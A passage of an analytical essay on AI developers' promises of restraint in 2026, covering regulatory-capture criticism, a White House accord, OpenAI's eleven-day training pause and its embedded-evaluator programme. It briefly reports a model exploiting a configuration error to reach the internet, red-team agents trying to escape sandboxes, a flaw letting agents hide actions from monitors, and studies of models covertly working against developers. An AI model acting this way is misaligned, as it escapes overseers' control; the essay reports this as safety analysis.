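David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and the speed limit. He also opposed Amodei's idea of exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

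The charge has an economic basis, since many compliance costs do not grow with company size. Suppose that safety reports and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 25 per cent for one that takes in $200 million.

Anthropic's policy recommends that governments spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which would answer this complaint if they did so. A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced companies would help smaller ones catch up. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. None of this answers Gomez's question of who writes the rules. If the leading companies supported limits that applied to them and not to their smaller competitors, that would be strong evidence against the charge, but it would be strong evidence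 for the charge if they insisted that everyone bear the same burden.

Selfish motives don't necessarily make restraint less safe or durable. In the running example, self-interest sustains joint restraint. But if part of the benefit of restraint depends on keeping others out, the excluded companies have more reason to race.

### What the government asked for

President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown, and his administration had long preferred light regulation, partly to stay ahead of China. In late September he signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. OpenAI says the companies agreed in the accord to independent assessments of their safety controls. Such assessments do not require anyone to slow down, so the accord was compatible with Trump's position.

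The accord made it harder to tell why companies acted as they did afterwards. Within three weeks, OpenAI had promised outside scrutiny twice, once to match a rival and once in an agreement with the president.

### What OpenAI carried out

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

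This pause fits the pattern of a shock. OpenAI paused after an incident at the company and resumed after making repairs, and its stated reasons for resuming did not mention rivals. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back for months while others advanced. It is also unclear how complete the repairs were. In a review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

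In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do. Less than two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic's initial public offering.

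OpenAI showed restraint in withholding GPT-6.1, a decision that had a commercial cost and is hard to explain as imitation of a rival. The timing of GPT-6.2 suggests that competition influenced its release, but Bloomberg reports no evidence that Anthropic's listing determined the date. If OpenAI published the safety criteria that GPT-6.1 failed and the date GPT-6.2 met them, outsiders could judge whether safety or competition set the schedule.

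The promise about evaluators led in November to a narrower programme, which OpenAI describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour after training | Six weeks |
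| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers |

The periods come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In METR's case, OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote, as Mother Jones noted.

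In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

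The terms do give the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

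Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not the pledge. The accord is the easier standard to meet, so citing it could be a way of retreating from the pledge.

ITPro infers that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord fits either view. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the announcement, but the company must have been negotiating with four organisations before then.

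Later conduct could help show which promise matters more. If Anthropic gives its evaluators fuller access and OpenAI then widens its own terms, rivalry is the more likely cause. If OpenAI does only what the accord requires, regardless of what Anthropic does, the more likely cause is the government. The disagreement also matters for expectations, because a rival that compares the November terms with the September promise may see this precedent as a failure.

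### Had anything become fixed by the end of 2026?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after 29 months, so an early, public promise of restraint did not bind even the company that made it. Less than six months later, OpenAI temporarily stopped frontier training, so the weakening of Anthropic's pledge did not lock the industry into racing.

Changing payoffs could explain both turns even if history played no role. Developers gave up little by showing restraint in 2023, when no model was near the dangerous thresholds, but by early 2026 restraint seemed to require giving up much more. The summer's incidents then made racing look worse. The students in Duffy and Fehr's experiment responded similarly to changing payoffs.

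A less hopeful reading is that developers raced throughout and only their language changed much, in which case racing may be more firmly established than the September statements suggest. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted eleven days, and within two months it had replaced the model it withheld. The best evidence would be a record of what each company gave up by holding back, such as how long it delayed each model, how much computing power it left unused and whether a rival overtook it in the meantime. That record would include GPT-6.1, so OpenAI did not race in every decision.

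The practice of publishing safety frameworks has lasted better than the promises in them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks voluntarily, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish them. This early choice has persisted partly because governments made it law, so a developer's reason to publish no longer depends on expecting its rivals to do the same.

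Showing that first moves decide the long-run norm would require comparing several industries with similar payoffs and different beginnings. Duffy and Fehr could compare fourteen groups of students, but there is only one AI industry. Its few leading companies watch one another and face the same shocks, so they are not independent cases, and its record of safety frameworks covers little more than three years.
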